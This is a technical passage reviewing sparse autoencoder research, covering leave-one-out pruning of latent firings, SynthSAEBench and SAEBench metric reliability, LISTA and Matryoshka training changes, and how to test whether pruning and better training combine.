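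If the other active latents are accurate, the only noise left in the leave-one-out score comes from the nine or so features that have no latent. With a typical overlap of 0.036, this noise has a standard deviation of about √9 × 4.4 × 0.036, or 0.5. Having 15 such features would raise it only to about 0.6. The halfway threshold is now five standard deviations above zero, so noise would exceed it on fewer than one input in a million. Nearly all genuine firings remain above it.

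Real SAEs will do worse than this because their directions and activations are imperfect, but the calculation explains why a single τ could work for all 4,096 latents when their features fire at similar strengths. If one feature typically fires at 1 and another at 10, the best τ for one could be useless for the other.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of firing strengths to as much as 10, F1 fell but MCC rose, because occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn. The same normal model helps explain why F1 fell. With an average strength of 4.9, practically no genuine firings are weaker than 1 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but about 3% are when it is 2, and about 22% when it is 5. No value of τ could separate these weak firings from noise of 0.5 or more without errors. At a standard deviation of 10, nearly a third of strengths would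 be exactly zero, because the generator replaces negative values with zero. No method could detect these firings, but the paper still counts them as appearances of the feature, so part of the fall in F1 is unavoidable.

Leave-one-out refinement might still outperform ordinary encoders on such data because its score is less noisy than their activations, but the margin would probably shrink.

### Overfitting by automated search

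Chanin and Bussmann both told their agents to raise scores on SynthSAEBench-16k and then reported scores on the same benchmark. A commenter under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* objected that an agent can try far more ideas than a person, and if it keeps whatever scores best, some of the apparent progress will be luck. The commenter was criticizing Chanin's experiment, but the objection applies equally to Bussmann's.

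The commenter contrasted it with one of his own team's projects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to build small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini model. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, scoring them on validation data. The final results came from test sets that shared no prompts with the training or validation data and differed from them in kind.

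Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early improvement on the validation data to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. The gains on the test sets were smaller than the validation scores had suggested, but a weighted error rate still fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the best design the search found. To reduce the influence of luck, the team ran several seeds for each design, and they recommend tracking extra metrics that the search does not optimise.

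Luck of this kind matters less on SynthSAEBench-16k because scores vary little between seeds. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, the standard deviation of F1 across five seeds is at most 0.005, and 0.002 for the Matryoshka SAE. The best of 100 seeds would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 0.005 for the Matryoshka SAE. Choosing a lucky seed could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.974 and 0.989, but almost none of the gap between 0.879 and 0.989. The generator can also produce unlimited new activations, so an SAE can't score well by memorising test examples.

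The more serious risk is that the agents found settings that suit only this one synthetic model. New samples don't protect against this, because they come from the same features with the same strengths, frequencies and hierarchy. A τ that works because genuine firings are close to 5 will keep working on every new sample from the benchmark, but may fail if the strengths change.

Chanin largely accepted the objection. He replied that much automated research, probably including a lot of his own study, will turn out to be optimizing for noise, but that such research is worthwhile if even a tenth of it yields a real insight. He had already written in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that Claude had probably overfit to this one model, and that he planned to build a suite of synthetic models with varied properties. Another commenter suggested checking whether the settings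 that work best on one variant also work on others.

Leave-one-out refinement would be easy to test this way because it has only one setting of its own, τ. A researcher could choose τ on the standard model, keep it fixed, and measure precision and recall on variants with different firing strengths and amounts of superposition. SynthSAEBench includes code to generate such variants, and training an SAE on one takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

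## Does pruning help on real language models?

It is still an open question whether leave-one-out refinement helps on language models. When Bussmann proposed it in March 2026, he said in a comment under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that he had not tested it on SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for language-model SAEs. None of the later studies described below reports such a test. The closest evidence comes from other ways of refining trained SAEs. That evidence is mixed, partly because SAEBench is not very good at detecting the kind of improvement that pruning should bring.

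### How SAEBench scores an SAE without known features

SAEBench measures how useful the latents are for tasks with known answers. It can't compute F1 or MCC, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

In sparse probing, SAEBench picks the k latents most informative about a label, such as whether a text is in French. It trains a logistic regression on those latents alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. The original version uses five datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, builds on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues and has 113 tasks.

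Because the probe sets its own threshold for each latent, only strong false firings are likely to matter. In the earlier two-latent example, no threshold on latent 2 correctly identifies which of the three inputs contain feature 2, but a threshold of 0.5 does once leave-one-out refinement has removed the false firing. A probe on both latents can do this without refinement by subtracting 0.6 times the activation of latent 1 from that of latent 2. This gives 0, 0.64 and 0.64 on the three inputs, the same as the leave-one-out scores. The benefit of refinement should therefore be largest when k is 1 and shrink as k grows.

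Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a few latents control one class without affecting similar classes. SAEBench trains a probe for each of four professions and finds the N latents whose removal most damages one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If a latent for nurses also fires on biographies of surgeons, zeroing it may damage the surgeon probe too, so removing the false firings should raise TPP. The same reasoning applies to the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, which also depends on zeroing latents.

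The automated interpretability score comes closest to measuring precision. One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. A stray firing on an unrelated text counts as a wrong prediction, so removing it should raise the score. But the score would also rise if the rule removed a genuine firing that the description does not cover.

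RAVEL, the last of the main quality scores, tests edits to facts about entities. For example, a researcher might use latents to change which country the model associates with a city. The "cause" score measures whether the edit works, and the "isolation" score measures whether other attributes, such as the city's language, stay the same. The disentanglement score is their average. A latent that fires falsely could make the edit less precise, so refinement might improve isolation.

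Refinement would have almost no effect on steering, another common use of SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, steered language models by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation. The size of the addition depends on a fixed scale for the latent, such as its highest activation, not on whether the latent fires on the current text. Across 90 SAEs, they found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between automated interpretability and steering performance, so a higher interpretability score after pruning would be weak evidence of better steering.

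### Whether the scores track accurate firing

Chanin audited these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). In one part, he trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench-16k and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, which let him compare each SAE's benchmark scores with its true accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for tasks based on features that the SAEs are wide enough to learn.

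| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing, the most dependable of the three, may not show the benefit of pruning. Leave-one-out refinement can raise F1 but leaves MCC unchanged, and sparse probing scores track MCC more closely than they track F1. These scores also have little room to improve on easy tasks. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

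In theory, false firings should affect TPP, but SAEs with more accurate firing scored lower on it. The comparison covers SAEs with different designs and L0 values, so it doesn't show how more accurate firing affects TPP when the dictionary stays the same. L0 may explain part of the result, because a higher L0 lowers F1 on this benchmark and could raise TPP for unrelated reasons. If so, a rule that removes a third of the active latents might lower TPP even if every removal were correct.

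SCR has a different problem. In Chanin's comparison, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an SAE with perfect directions and activations when 10 latents were removed. On Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP fell during training when 500 latents were removed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

He could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because they need real text or a real language model. Instead, he tested whether they depend on the decoder by shuffling the decoder directions of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent kept its encoder row but received another latent's direction. TPP and SCR fell to about zero, and RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change, because they use only the activations.

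Leave-one-out refinement would change this, because it uses the decoder to decide which activations survive. A useful control would be to run the rule once with the real decoder and once with a shuffled one, setting τ so that both remove the same number of firings. If sparse probing improved equally in both cases, the improvement would come from having fewer firings, not from the information in the residual.

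### Noise and the cost of a test

Chanin also measured how much the scores vary between runs on the same SAE. He ran each evaluation with five random seeds on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. He used the spread in scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 95% level.

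| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single comparison could detect a change in TPP only if the change were nearly as large as the score itself. TPP is even noisier at the usual setting of 10 latents removed, where its standard deviation is 39% of the average. The sae-probes version of sparse probing is much more precise than the original, probably because it averages over many more tasks.

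These figures cover only the evaluation. Training adds more variation, because SAEs with the same settings but different seeds also get different scores. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B with three seeds each. For nine of the scores, including TPP and SCR at their usual settings, a different variant scored best with each seed, so training each variant only once would have produced a winner that depended mostly on chance.

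It is therefore expensive to show that a new SAE design is better. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin estimates that a proper evaluation of one architecture change can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute, because it requires several seeds and L0 values. Even then, the scores may conflict, with TPP rising while SCR falls.

As Bussmann pointed out, leave-one-out refinement avoids most of this cost. It needs no training, so a researcher can score the same SAE with and without it. Both versions have the same weights, so random variation in training can't affect the comparison. Using the same seed for both evaluations would remove some of the remaining noise, since the probes would train on the same texts and the language model would describe the same latents. The gain may be small. When Chanin fixed the choice of latents for automated interpretability, the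 standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on one SAE but hardly changed on three others.

Those four SAEs are public. Two are for Gemma 2 2B, one is for GPT-2 Small and one is for Llama 3.1 8B, so a first test could cover three model families without training anything. It would still need a baseline with the same L0, as on the synthetic benchmark. The sae-probes score with one latent looks like the best main measure, because it is precise and leaves the probe the least scope to correct false firings.

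### Refinement of trained SAEs on Pythia and Gemma

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to such a test. They argue that several known SAE faults arise because one encoder has to serve every input. These faults include dead latents, latents that fire on too many inputs, and features split among several latents. They tested this idea by reducing the encoder's role in two ways. Semi-amortised inference starts from the encoder's code and improves it separately for each input, and non-amortised inference solves for each code from scratch. They report that these changes made several of the faults significantly less severe.

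*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, a paper from October 2026, gives a less favourable account of the same experiments. Extra steps of ISTA, the iterative method that adjusts the whole code at once, improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed their probe scores. Solving from scratch split features among more latents in TopK SAEs for Gemma and increased the number of dead latents in standard SAEs for Pythia. The clearest benefits were on Pythia-160M, where both kinds of inference made targeted edits to probes more selective and generally raised the scores for interventions on the model's output.

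The better reconstructions are expected, because ISTA mainly reduces reconstruction error. The flat probe scores could mean that the extra steps did not make the latents fire more accurately, or that they did but the probes had already compensated for the inaccurate firing. The rise in selectivity on Pythia fits the second explanation, since turning off a latent with fewer false firings should do less damage to other classes. But TPP is meant to measure this selectivity, and Chanin's audit gives little reason to trust small changes in TPP scores.

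These results also do not transfer directly to leave-one-out refinement, because the gains on Pythia may come from adjusting the strengths of active latents or switching on new ones, and Bussmann's rule can do neither. The increase in dead latents is a more direct concern, because the rule removes every firing of a latent if they all score below τ. A test should therefore count how many latents never fire after refinement.

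The October paper also has a theoretical result that applies to JumpReLU SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, and to BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. The encoders in these SAEs compute a single weighted sum for each feature. The result assumes that features are either present or absent and that random noise is added to the input. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no encoder of this kind can give the exact probability that the feature is present. Such encoders could therefore be improved, but the result doesn't show how much the improvement would matter on a language model.

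The paper's main proposal, BeFOND, has no encoder and instead finds each code through repeated updates in which overlapping latents suppress one another. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 latents, it scored 0.789 on one-latent probing, compared with 0.774 for both a Matryoshka SAE and the corresponding Gemma Scope SAE. It scored 0.827 on RAVEL disentanglement, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. Both gains are larger than the smallest reliable differences that Chanin measured on a narrower SAE. The gaps between methods were smaller with five latents per probe, which is consistent with larger probes correcting some of the interference themselves.

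However, BeFOND also learns its own dictionary, so its success does not show that better inference would help an existing SAE. In one of the paper's comparisons, a second model also inferred its codes iteratively but learned its dictionary with Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. It scored only 0.751 on one-latent probing and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the ordinary SAEs, so iterative inference was evidently not enough without a good way to learn the dictionary.

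The synthetic results for matching pursuit seem to carry over to real language models. In a December 2025 experiment, summarised in the October paper, Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse on sparse probing, the same pattern as on SynthSAEBench. This is some evidence that the benchmark captures a real danger of fitting the residual too closely. It does not show that the benchmark predicts whether a method that only removes latents will work.

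Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that bringing an encoder's codes closer to the best sparse codes for its dictionary does not establish that those codes represent the intended features.

### Cleaner firing with the wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the learned directions matter by comparing fully trained SAEs with three baselines that kept either the SAE's directions or its pattern of activations random. The baselines scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

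Chanin's shuffled decoder helps explain the first two results, since those scores ignore the decoder. It does not explain the third, because shuffling ruined every score that depended on edits. The results may differ because Korznikov and colleagues trained the rest of each SAE around its random part, whereas Chanin's shuffled decoder no longer matched its encoder.

Enough randomness does lower the scores. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as a trained one. Its sparse probing accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE, and its interpretability score was 0.69, compared with 0.79. The scores therefore reflect some of what an SAE learns, but a random SAE still achieves most of a trained SAE's score, and partly random SAEs score only slightly below fully trained ones. For interpretability, that last difference is 0.03,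 about twice the smallest reliable difference. An improvement from pruning could easily be smaller.

For some purposes, cleaner firing is valuable even if the decoder directions are poor. A researcher who wants to find every text about a subject needs a latent that fires at the right times, and its decoder direction doesn't matter. But leave-one-out refinement is badly suited to such a latent, because it scores each firing using the decoder direction. Suppose an encoder detects a feature perfectly, but the latent's decoder direction has a cosine of c with the feature's true direction. If the feature is present alone at strength m, the latent's score is mc. At a strength of 4, the score is 3.2 when c is 0.8 but only 0.4 when c is 0.1, so the rule could remove most of the firings of an excellent detector.

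The pruning rule can also keep latents that don't correspond to any feature, because these may score highly if the encoder has learned to reconstruct its inputs from random directions.

Researchers disagree about how often real SAEs have such poor directions. Using their own synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The same kinds of SAE do much better on SynthSAEBench, where the best designs average a cosine of around 0.75 to 0.8 with the matched features. The two results use different data and different measures of success, and neither establishes how common poor directions are in SAEs trained on language models. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, improving the directions should take priority over improving the pruning.

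### Properties of real activations that could break the rule

Even with good directions, a single threshold τ works well only if genuine firings have similar strengths, as they do on SynthSAEBench. The true strengths in a language model are unknown, but the thresholds that SAEs learn are a clue. In the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin examined, they range from 2.59 to 16.76, with an average of 3.13. A τ of 3 might suit a typical latent, but for the latent with the highest threshold, it would keep a firing of 17 even if the rest of the code accounted for 13 of it, because the remaining 4 is still above τ. A simple adjustment would be to set τ to a fixed fraction of each latent's own threshold, but nobody has reported trying it.

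Weak firings are harder to deal with because a real feature may come in degrees. A text can be slightly formal or mildly critical, and a low score could then accurately measure a weak feature. JumpReLU SAEs already discard the weakest activations. No latent in this Gemma Scope SAE can fire below 2.59, so the remaining false firings are all fairly strong, and the rule would have to separate them from genuine firings of similar size.

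Gemma Scope SAEs also have more active latents, with an L0 of about 125 here, compared with the 25 that suits SynthSAEBench. Each active latent adds error to the scores of the others. Gemma 2 2B's larger space partly offsets this, because it has 2,304 dimensions, three times as many as the synthetic model, and random directions overlap less in more dimensions. If the errors have random signs and a typical size e, they add up to about √124 × 0.021 × e, or 0.23e, compared with 0.18e on the synthetic benchmark. Like the earlier estimate, this one is optimistic because it assumes that directions overlap only by chance.

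Some features may not be single directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that treat a feature as a subspace or a curved surface. The day of the week, for example, could be a position on a circle, which an SAE might cover with a ring of overlapping latents. Suppose three neighbouring latents in the ring, 30° apart, reconstruct a point at distance 4 from the centre by firing at about 1.46 each. The residual is zero, so each latent's score equals its activation. A τ of 2 would remove all three and lose the day of the week, although a single latent carrying the same information would have scored 4. This problem cannot appear in SynthSAEBench, because every feature there is a fixed direction.

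The number of features in a language model is also unknown, so the amount of noise in the residual is unknown too. On SynthSAEBench, about nine of the features present on a typical input have no latent, few enough for the scores to remain accurate. On a real model, there might be hundreds of such features. A researcher could estimate the noise's effect on the scores from the scores of inactive latents, which the code already computes but doesn't use. The spread of these scores over thousands of latents shows how large a score can get when a latent's feature is probably absent. If that spread were close to the scores of the active latents, no choice of τ would work. This method would overestimate the effect somewhat, because some inactive latents belong to features that the encoder missed.

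## Do the gains add to those of better training?

Chanin's March 2026 experiment improved SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k by changing their training and encoder, without pruning afterwards. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*). Bussmann's agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with leave-one-out refinement. Nobody has published a test of the two methods together, and one of Chanin's changes is closely related to the pruning rule.

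### The training changes

Claude started from the Matryoshka SAE, the best design in the benchmark's original results. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested parts of the dictionary:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and m might take the values 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. Bussmann, one of the design's developers, uses the features "starts with E" and "elephant" to explain how this discourages absorption. In an ordinary SAE, the "elephant" latent can absorb the "starts with E" direction, so the "starts with E" latent stays off for the word "elephant". In a Matryoshka SAE, if "starts with E" is an early latent and "elephant" a late one, the loss rises when the "starts with E" latent stays off for that word.

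This benefit extends to language models. Bussmann says that Matryoshka SAEs dramatically improved the score on a first-letter test of absorption for Gemma 2 2B. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, his 2025 paper with three colleagues, also reports better results on probing and concept erasure but slightly worse reconstruction.

Claude's loop added five changes to this design. One was to start training with a larger k than the final SAE needs and lower it steadily. Chanin doesn't explain why this helps, but a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* suggests a reason. With 50 features and 11 present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, while an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. Starting with a high k may therefore let the SAE find good directions before k falls. It can't prevent the damage if the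 final k is too low, since in their smaller toy model training corrupted even a dictionary that started out correct.

By default, the first 128 latents in the Matryoshka autoencoder take part in all four reconstructions, so all four losses adjust them. Claude got better results by blocking the adjustments from the 512- and 2,048-latent losses and keeping those from the full reconstruction. The intermediate losses may have been pushing the early latents to compensate for features that only later latents represent.

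The other change to the levels was to sort the latents by firing frequency before computing the losses. Without sorting, a latent's position in the dictionary fixes its level, so if a late latent learns a common feature, training has to unlearn it there and relearn it in an earlier latent. Sorting instead moves the latent itself, and it also puts dead latents in the outermost level, where they are easier to revive.

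The fourth change, the TERM loss, gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It replaces the average loss over N inputs with

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ_n exp(tℓ_n)]

where ℓ_n is the loss on input n and t sets the strength of the tilt. Each input then counts in proportion to exp(tℓ_n). Claude used a t of about 0.002, so an input whose loss is 100 higher than another's counts about 1.22 times as much. Chanin describes the improvement as very minor.

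The last change was a new encoder based on LISTA, the trained version of the iterative method ISTA. Chanin credits it with a few percentage points but doesn't give a separate score for each change, so it is unclear how much of the rise in F1 came from better directions and how much from better encoding.

### How the LISTA encoder resembles pruning

An ordinary SAE encoder is already one step of LISTA. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that an SAE has the form of a one-layer LISTA network, trained without the known codes that the original method used. Claude's encoder adds a second, partial step:

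1. Compute the encoder's scores h as usual and keep the largest ones across the batch as activations a.
2. Find the residual r that these activations leave.
3. Add 0.3 W_enc r to the scores h.
4. Select the largest scores again, and use them as the final activations.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) helps explain why a second step is useful. In an optimal sparse code, each latent's activation depends on a weighted sum of the input and on inhibition from the other active latents. An ordinary encoder computes only the weighted sum. This is enough if no two latents' directions have a positive dot product, but a space of D dimensions can contain at most 2D such directions. In 768 dimensions that is 1,536, well below the 4,096 latents of a standard SAE for the benchmark. Some correction after the first pass should therefore remain useful however well the SAE is trained.

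Leave-one-out refinement makes a similar correction. If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, with length 1, the leave-one-out score s_i is the same as one ISTA step of size 1 on an active latent, as noted earlier. Claude's encoder takes a step of 0.3, which gives

h_i = a_i + 0.3 r · d_i = 0.7a_i + 0.3s_i

The new score is a weighted average of the old activation and the leave-one-out score. In the earlier example of two overlapping latents, the three sets of numbers are:

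| Features present | Encoder activations | LISTA scores | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | 2 and 1.2 | 1.78 and 0.84 | 1.28 and 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 1 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.42 and 0.89 | 0 and 0.64 |
| Both, at those strengths | 2.6 and 2.2 | 2.20 and 1.73 | 1.28 and 0.64 |

After the LISTA step, a threshold between 0.84 and 0.89 narrowly separates latent 2's false firing from its genuine firings. The gap between their leave-one-out scores is much wider.

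Unlike leave-one-out refinement, the LISTA encoder replaces the old activations and updates inactive latents, as ISTA does. Claude also trained the SAE through both steps, so the encoder and dictionary could adapt to the correction.

The match is also only approximate in a real SAE, because encoder rows and decoder directions often differ. Brzozowski and Chung propose a training method that keeps the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at exactly 1. With this constraint, a LISTA step of size 1 gives a leave-one-out value even if the two vectors differ. The result, a_i + w_i · r, is the dot product of the encoder row w_i with the part of the input that the other active latents leave unexplained.

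Chanin and Claude found that with more than three correction passes, or a learned step size, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Chanin attributes this to overfitting, as with matching pursuit. His published pseudo-code suggests another possible cause. From the second pass on, it subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous residual instead of from the input, which removes most of the signal twice. If the code he ran does the same, the tests with several passes are weak evidence of how a correct version would perform.

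### Errors that only training can fix

The best argument for combining the methods is that training can correct decoder directions, while pruning leaves them as they are. The main fault in the directions on this benchmark is probably hedging, which arises even when a latent fires perfectly. Suppose that an SAE has a latent for feature f but none for a correlated feature g. The two directions are perpendicular with length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. If the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when f is present, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is

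f + (p − q)g

where p is the probability that g is present when f is, and q is the probability that g is present when f is not. (The decoder bias accounts for the rest of g.) If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the direction is f + 0.5g, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the true feature. If the features tend to exclude each other, the latent acquires a negative component of g. A low L0 has a similar effect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

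Hedging also limits what better training can achieve. Chanin's improved SAE reached an MCC of 0.84, two thirds of the way from 0.78 to the 0.87 of a decoder trained on the true firings. He doubts that an SAE of this width can go higher without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

Rarity is another cause of poorly learned feature directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that, with the codes held fixed, plain gradient descent takes longer to learn the direction of a rare feature, by a factor of at least the ratio of the highest firing frequency to the lowest. On SynthSAEBench-16k, this ratio is 800. Under further simplifying assumptions, Adam, the usual optimiser, reduces the factor to roughly the square root of the ratio, about 28. A better optimiser could reduce it further, which a rule for removing firings could not do.

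Better directions should also make pruning more accurate. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.78 with its feature, and the rest of its direction comes from a single other feature that has no latent. If each feature appears alone at strength 4, the latent's leave-one-out score is about 3.1 for its own feature and 2.5 for the other. At a cosine of 0.84, the scores are about 3.4 and 2.2, so the range of τ that separates them doubles in width, from about 0.6 to 1.2. This is an extreme case, because the wrong part of a direction usually mixes many features.

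Training can also recover firings that the encoder would otherwise miss, as when the Matryoshka losses keep the "starts with E" feature active on "elephant". Leave-one-out refinement can't recover these firings, so the methods complement each other in this respect.

Pruning could make training easier, because the L0 that gives the best directions may be higher than the L0 that gives the most accurate firings. A researcher could train at a fairly high L0 to avoid the pressure to mix features, and then prune.

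In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA's accuracy depended heavily on dictionary quality. If the same is true of leave-one-out refinement, it should work better on Chanin's improved SAE than on the standard one.

### How much is left to gain

The gains may not simply add, because training and pruning remove some of the same false firings. In the two-latent example, a LISTA encoder with a threshold of 0.86 makes no mistakes, so pruning has nothing to remove. With a threshold of 0.5, latent 2's false firing remains at 0.84. Its leave-one-out score on the new code is about 0.13, so pruning could still remove it. How much pruning adds to LISTA therefore depends partly on the encoder's threshold.

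F1 also has a maximum of 1, so a perfect pruning rule, which removes every false firing and no genuine one, raises it less on a stronger SAE. Chanin doesn't give precision and recall separately for his improved SAE, but if both are 0.97, perfect pruning would raise F1 by 0.015, to 0.985. If both are 0.88, as on the weaker SAE, it would raise F1 by 0.056, to 0.936.

Perfect pruning cuts the shortfall from 1 by about half in both cases, from 0.12 to 0.064 and from 0.03 to 0.015. The shortfall is more informative here than the raw gains, which would make the overlap between pruning and better training look large.

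A more permissive encoder would raise this limit, but the rule would then have to remove more false firings, including some that better training had already eliminated.

### Testing the combination

Bussmann reports a score of 0.989 with pruning, but doesn't describe the SAE or give its score without pruning. The difference from Chanin's 0.97 could come from the pruning rule, a better SAE, or both, so we can't tell from this result whether pruning's gains add to those of better training.

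A combination can beat one of its parts without adding anything to the other. Brzozowski and Chung combined their training method with p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training. With p-annealing alone, about 73% of latents were alive, and with both methods nearly all were. They conclude that the two work together without interference. But their method also leaves almost no dead latents when used alone, so on this measure p-annealing added nothing to it. (The combination did explain more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels.)

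A proper test would compare SAEs trained the standard way with SAEs trained with Chanin's changes, scoring each one with and without leave-one-out refinement. The unpruned versions would need a higher global threshold so that all four groups have the same L0. The researcher would choose τ and the training settings on the standard benchmark model, then freeze them and score all four groups on synthetic models that neither team's agents had used.

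In an invented example, pruning raises F1 from 0.880 to 0.930 after standard training, and improved training without pruning scores 0.970. The gain of 0.050 is 42% of the gap between the standard SAE's score and a perfect F1 of 1. The table shows three possible scores for improved training with pruning. The interaction is the gain from pruning after improved training minus the gain from pruning after standard training.

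| Invented F1 with both | Gain from pruning | Interaction | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.005 | −0.045 | 17% |
| 0.9825 | 0.0125 | −0.0375 | 42% |
| 0.990 | 0.020 | −0.030 | 67% |

The interaction is negative in every row, because full addition would require an impossible F1 of 1.02. The share of the shortfall that pruning removes, shown in the last column, separates the cases better. At an F1 of 0.975, this share is much smaller than after standard training, which would suggest that the two methods mostly fix the same errors. At 0.9825 the share is the same, as it would be if the methods worked independently. At 0.990 it is larger, as one would expect if better directions make the scores more accurate. Separate counts of false and missed firings would help confirm any of these readings.

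The test should also include a version of the improved training without the LISTA encoder. If pruning helps that version but adds little when LISTA is added, the overlap comes from the encoder, not the other training changes.

At about 20 minutes per SAE, three training recipes with five seeds each would take only about five hours on one GPU for each synthetic model.

### Pruning during training

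In reply to Bussmann, Chanin suggested also applying leave-one-out refinement during training and backpropagating through it, which would adjust the weights to reduce the error of the pruned reconstruction. Bussmann thought this could work but worried about "weird dynamics", because nothing would penalise unhelpful latents for firing strongly.

The two-latent example shows how this could go wrong. When feature 1 is present at strength 2, latent 2 fires falsely at 1.2, and the rule removes it. The pruned reconstruction is perfect, so minimizing its error doesn't weaken latent 2. Training on other inputs could then strengthen this false firing. If it reaches 3, it lowers latent 1's score to 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. With τ = 0.5, the rule now removes both latents, and the squared error is 4. Neither latent's activation affects the pruned output, so backpropagation can't correct either of them on this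 input.

Chanin's experience with LISTA is another reason for caution. His encoder passes gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, to latents it selects in the first pass but drops in the second. This made him uneasy, so he tried blocking those gradients, but the results got worse for reasons he doesn't fully understand. Training through the pruning rule would automatically block similar gradients.

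Bussmann suggested using the rule as an auxiliary loss instead, without specifying its form. One option would be to keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and also penalize the activation of every latent that the rule removes. In the example, the ordinary loss pushes both activations down, by amounts proportional to 1.44 and 2.4, even though latent 1 is correct. The extra penalty would push down only latent 2's activation.

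This penalty could do harm where the rule is wrong. If an "elephant" latent has absorbed the "starts with E" direction, the "starts with E" latent can get a score of zero when it correctly fires on "elephant". Training would then suppress that correct activation, which is the fault the Matryoshka losses are meant to prevent.

Some evidence suggests that suppressing latents during training can improve a dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* removed the interactions between overlapping latents from BeFOND, its encoder-free model. The model then recovered the true directions less well, and the decline was larger when features overlapped more. Restoring only the suppressive interactions brought back much of the accuracy. With only the interactions that strengthen other latents, the model activated nearly its whole dictionary and recovered the directions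 less well. Leave-one-out refinement only suppresses latents, but it switches them off in a single step, while BeFOND adjusts them gradually over many updates.

### Whether the training changes transfer to language models

Chanin has not shown that his full set of changes works on language models. He says that LISTA with a step of 0.3 seems to break on them, and that with smaller steps he can't distinguish any benefit from noise. He thinks frequency sorting is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would require training many more SAEs.

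The step size may be part of the problem. On SynthSAEBench, it is already somewhat above the usual safe limit for repeated ISTA steps, which is at most 0.19. The limit falls as the number of latents per dimension rises, and for an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B it is at most about 0.035. A single step can't diverge, but one this far above the limit could give many inactive latents large and misleading corrections. Leave-one-out refinement avoids this because it uses the scores only to choose among latents that are already active.

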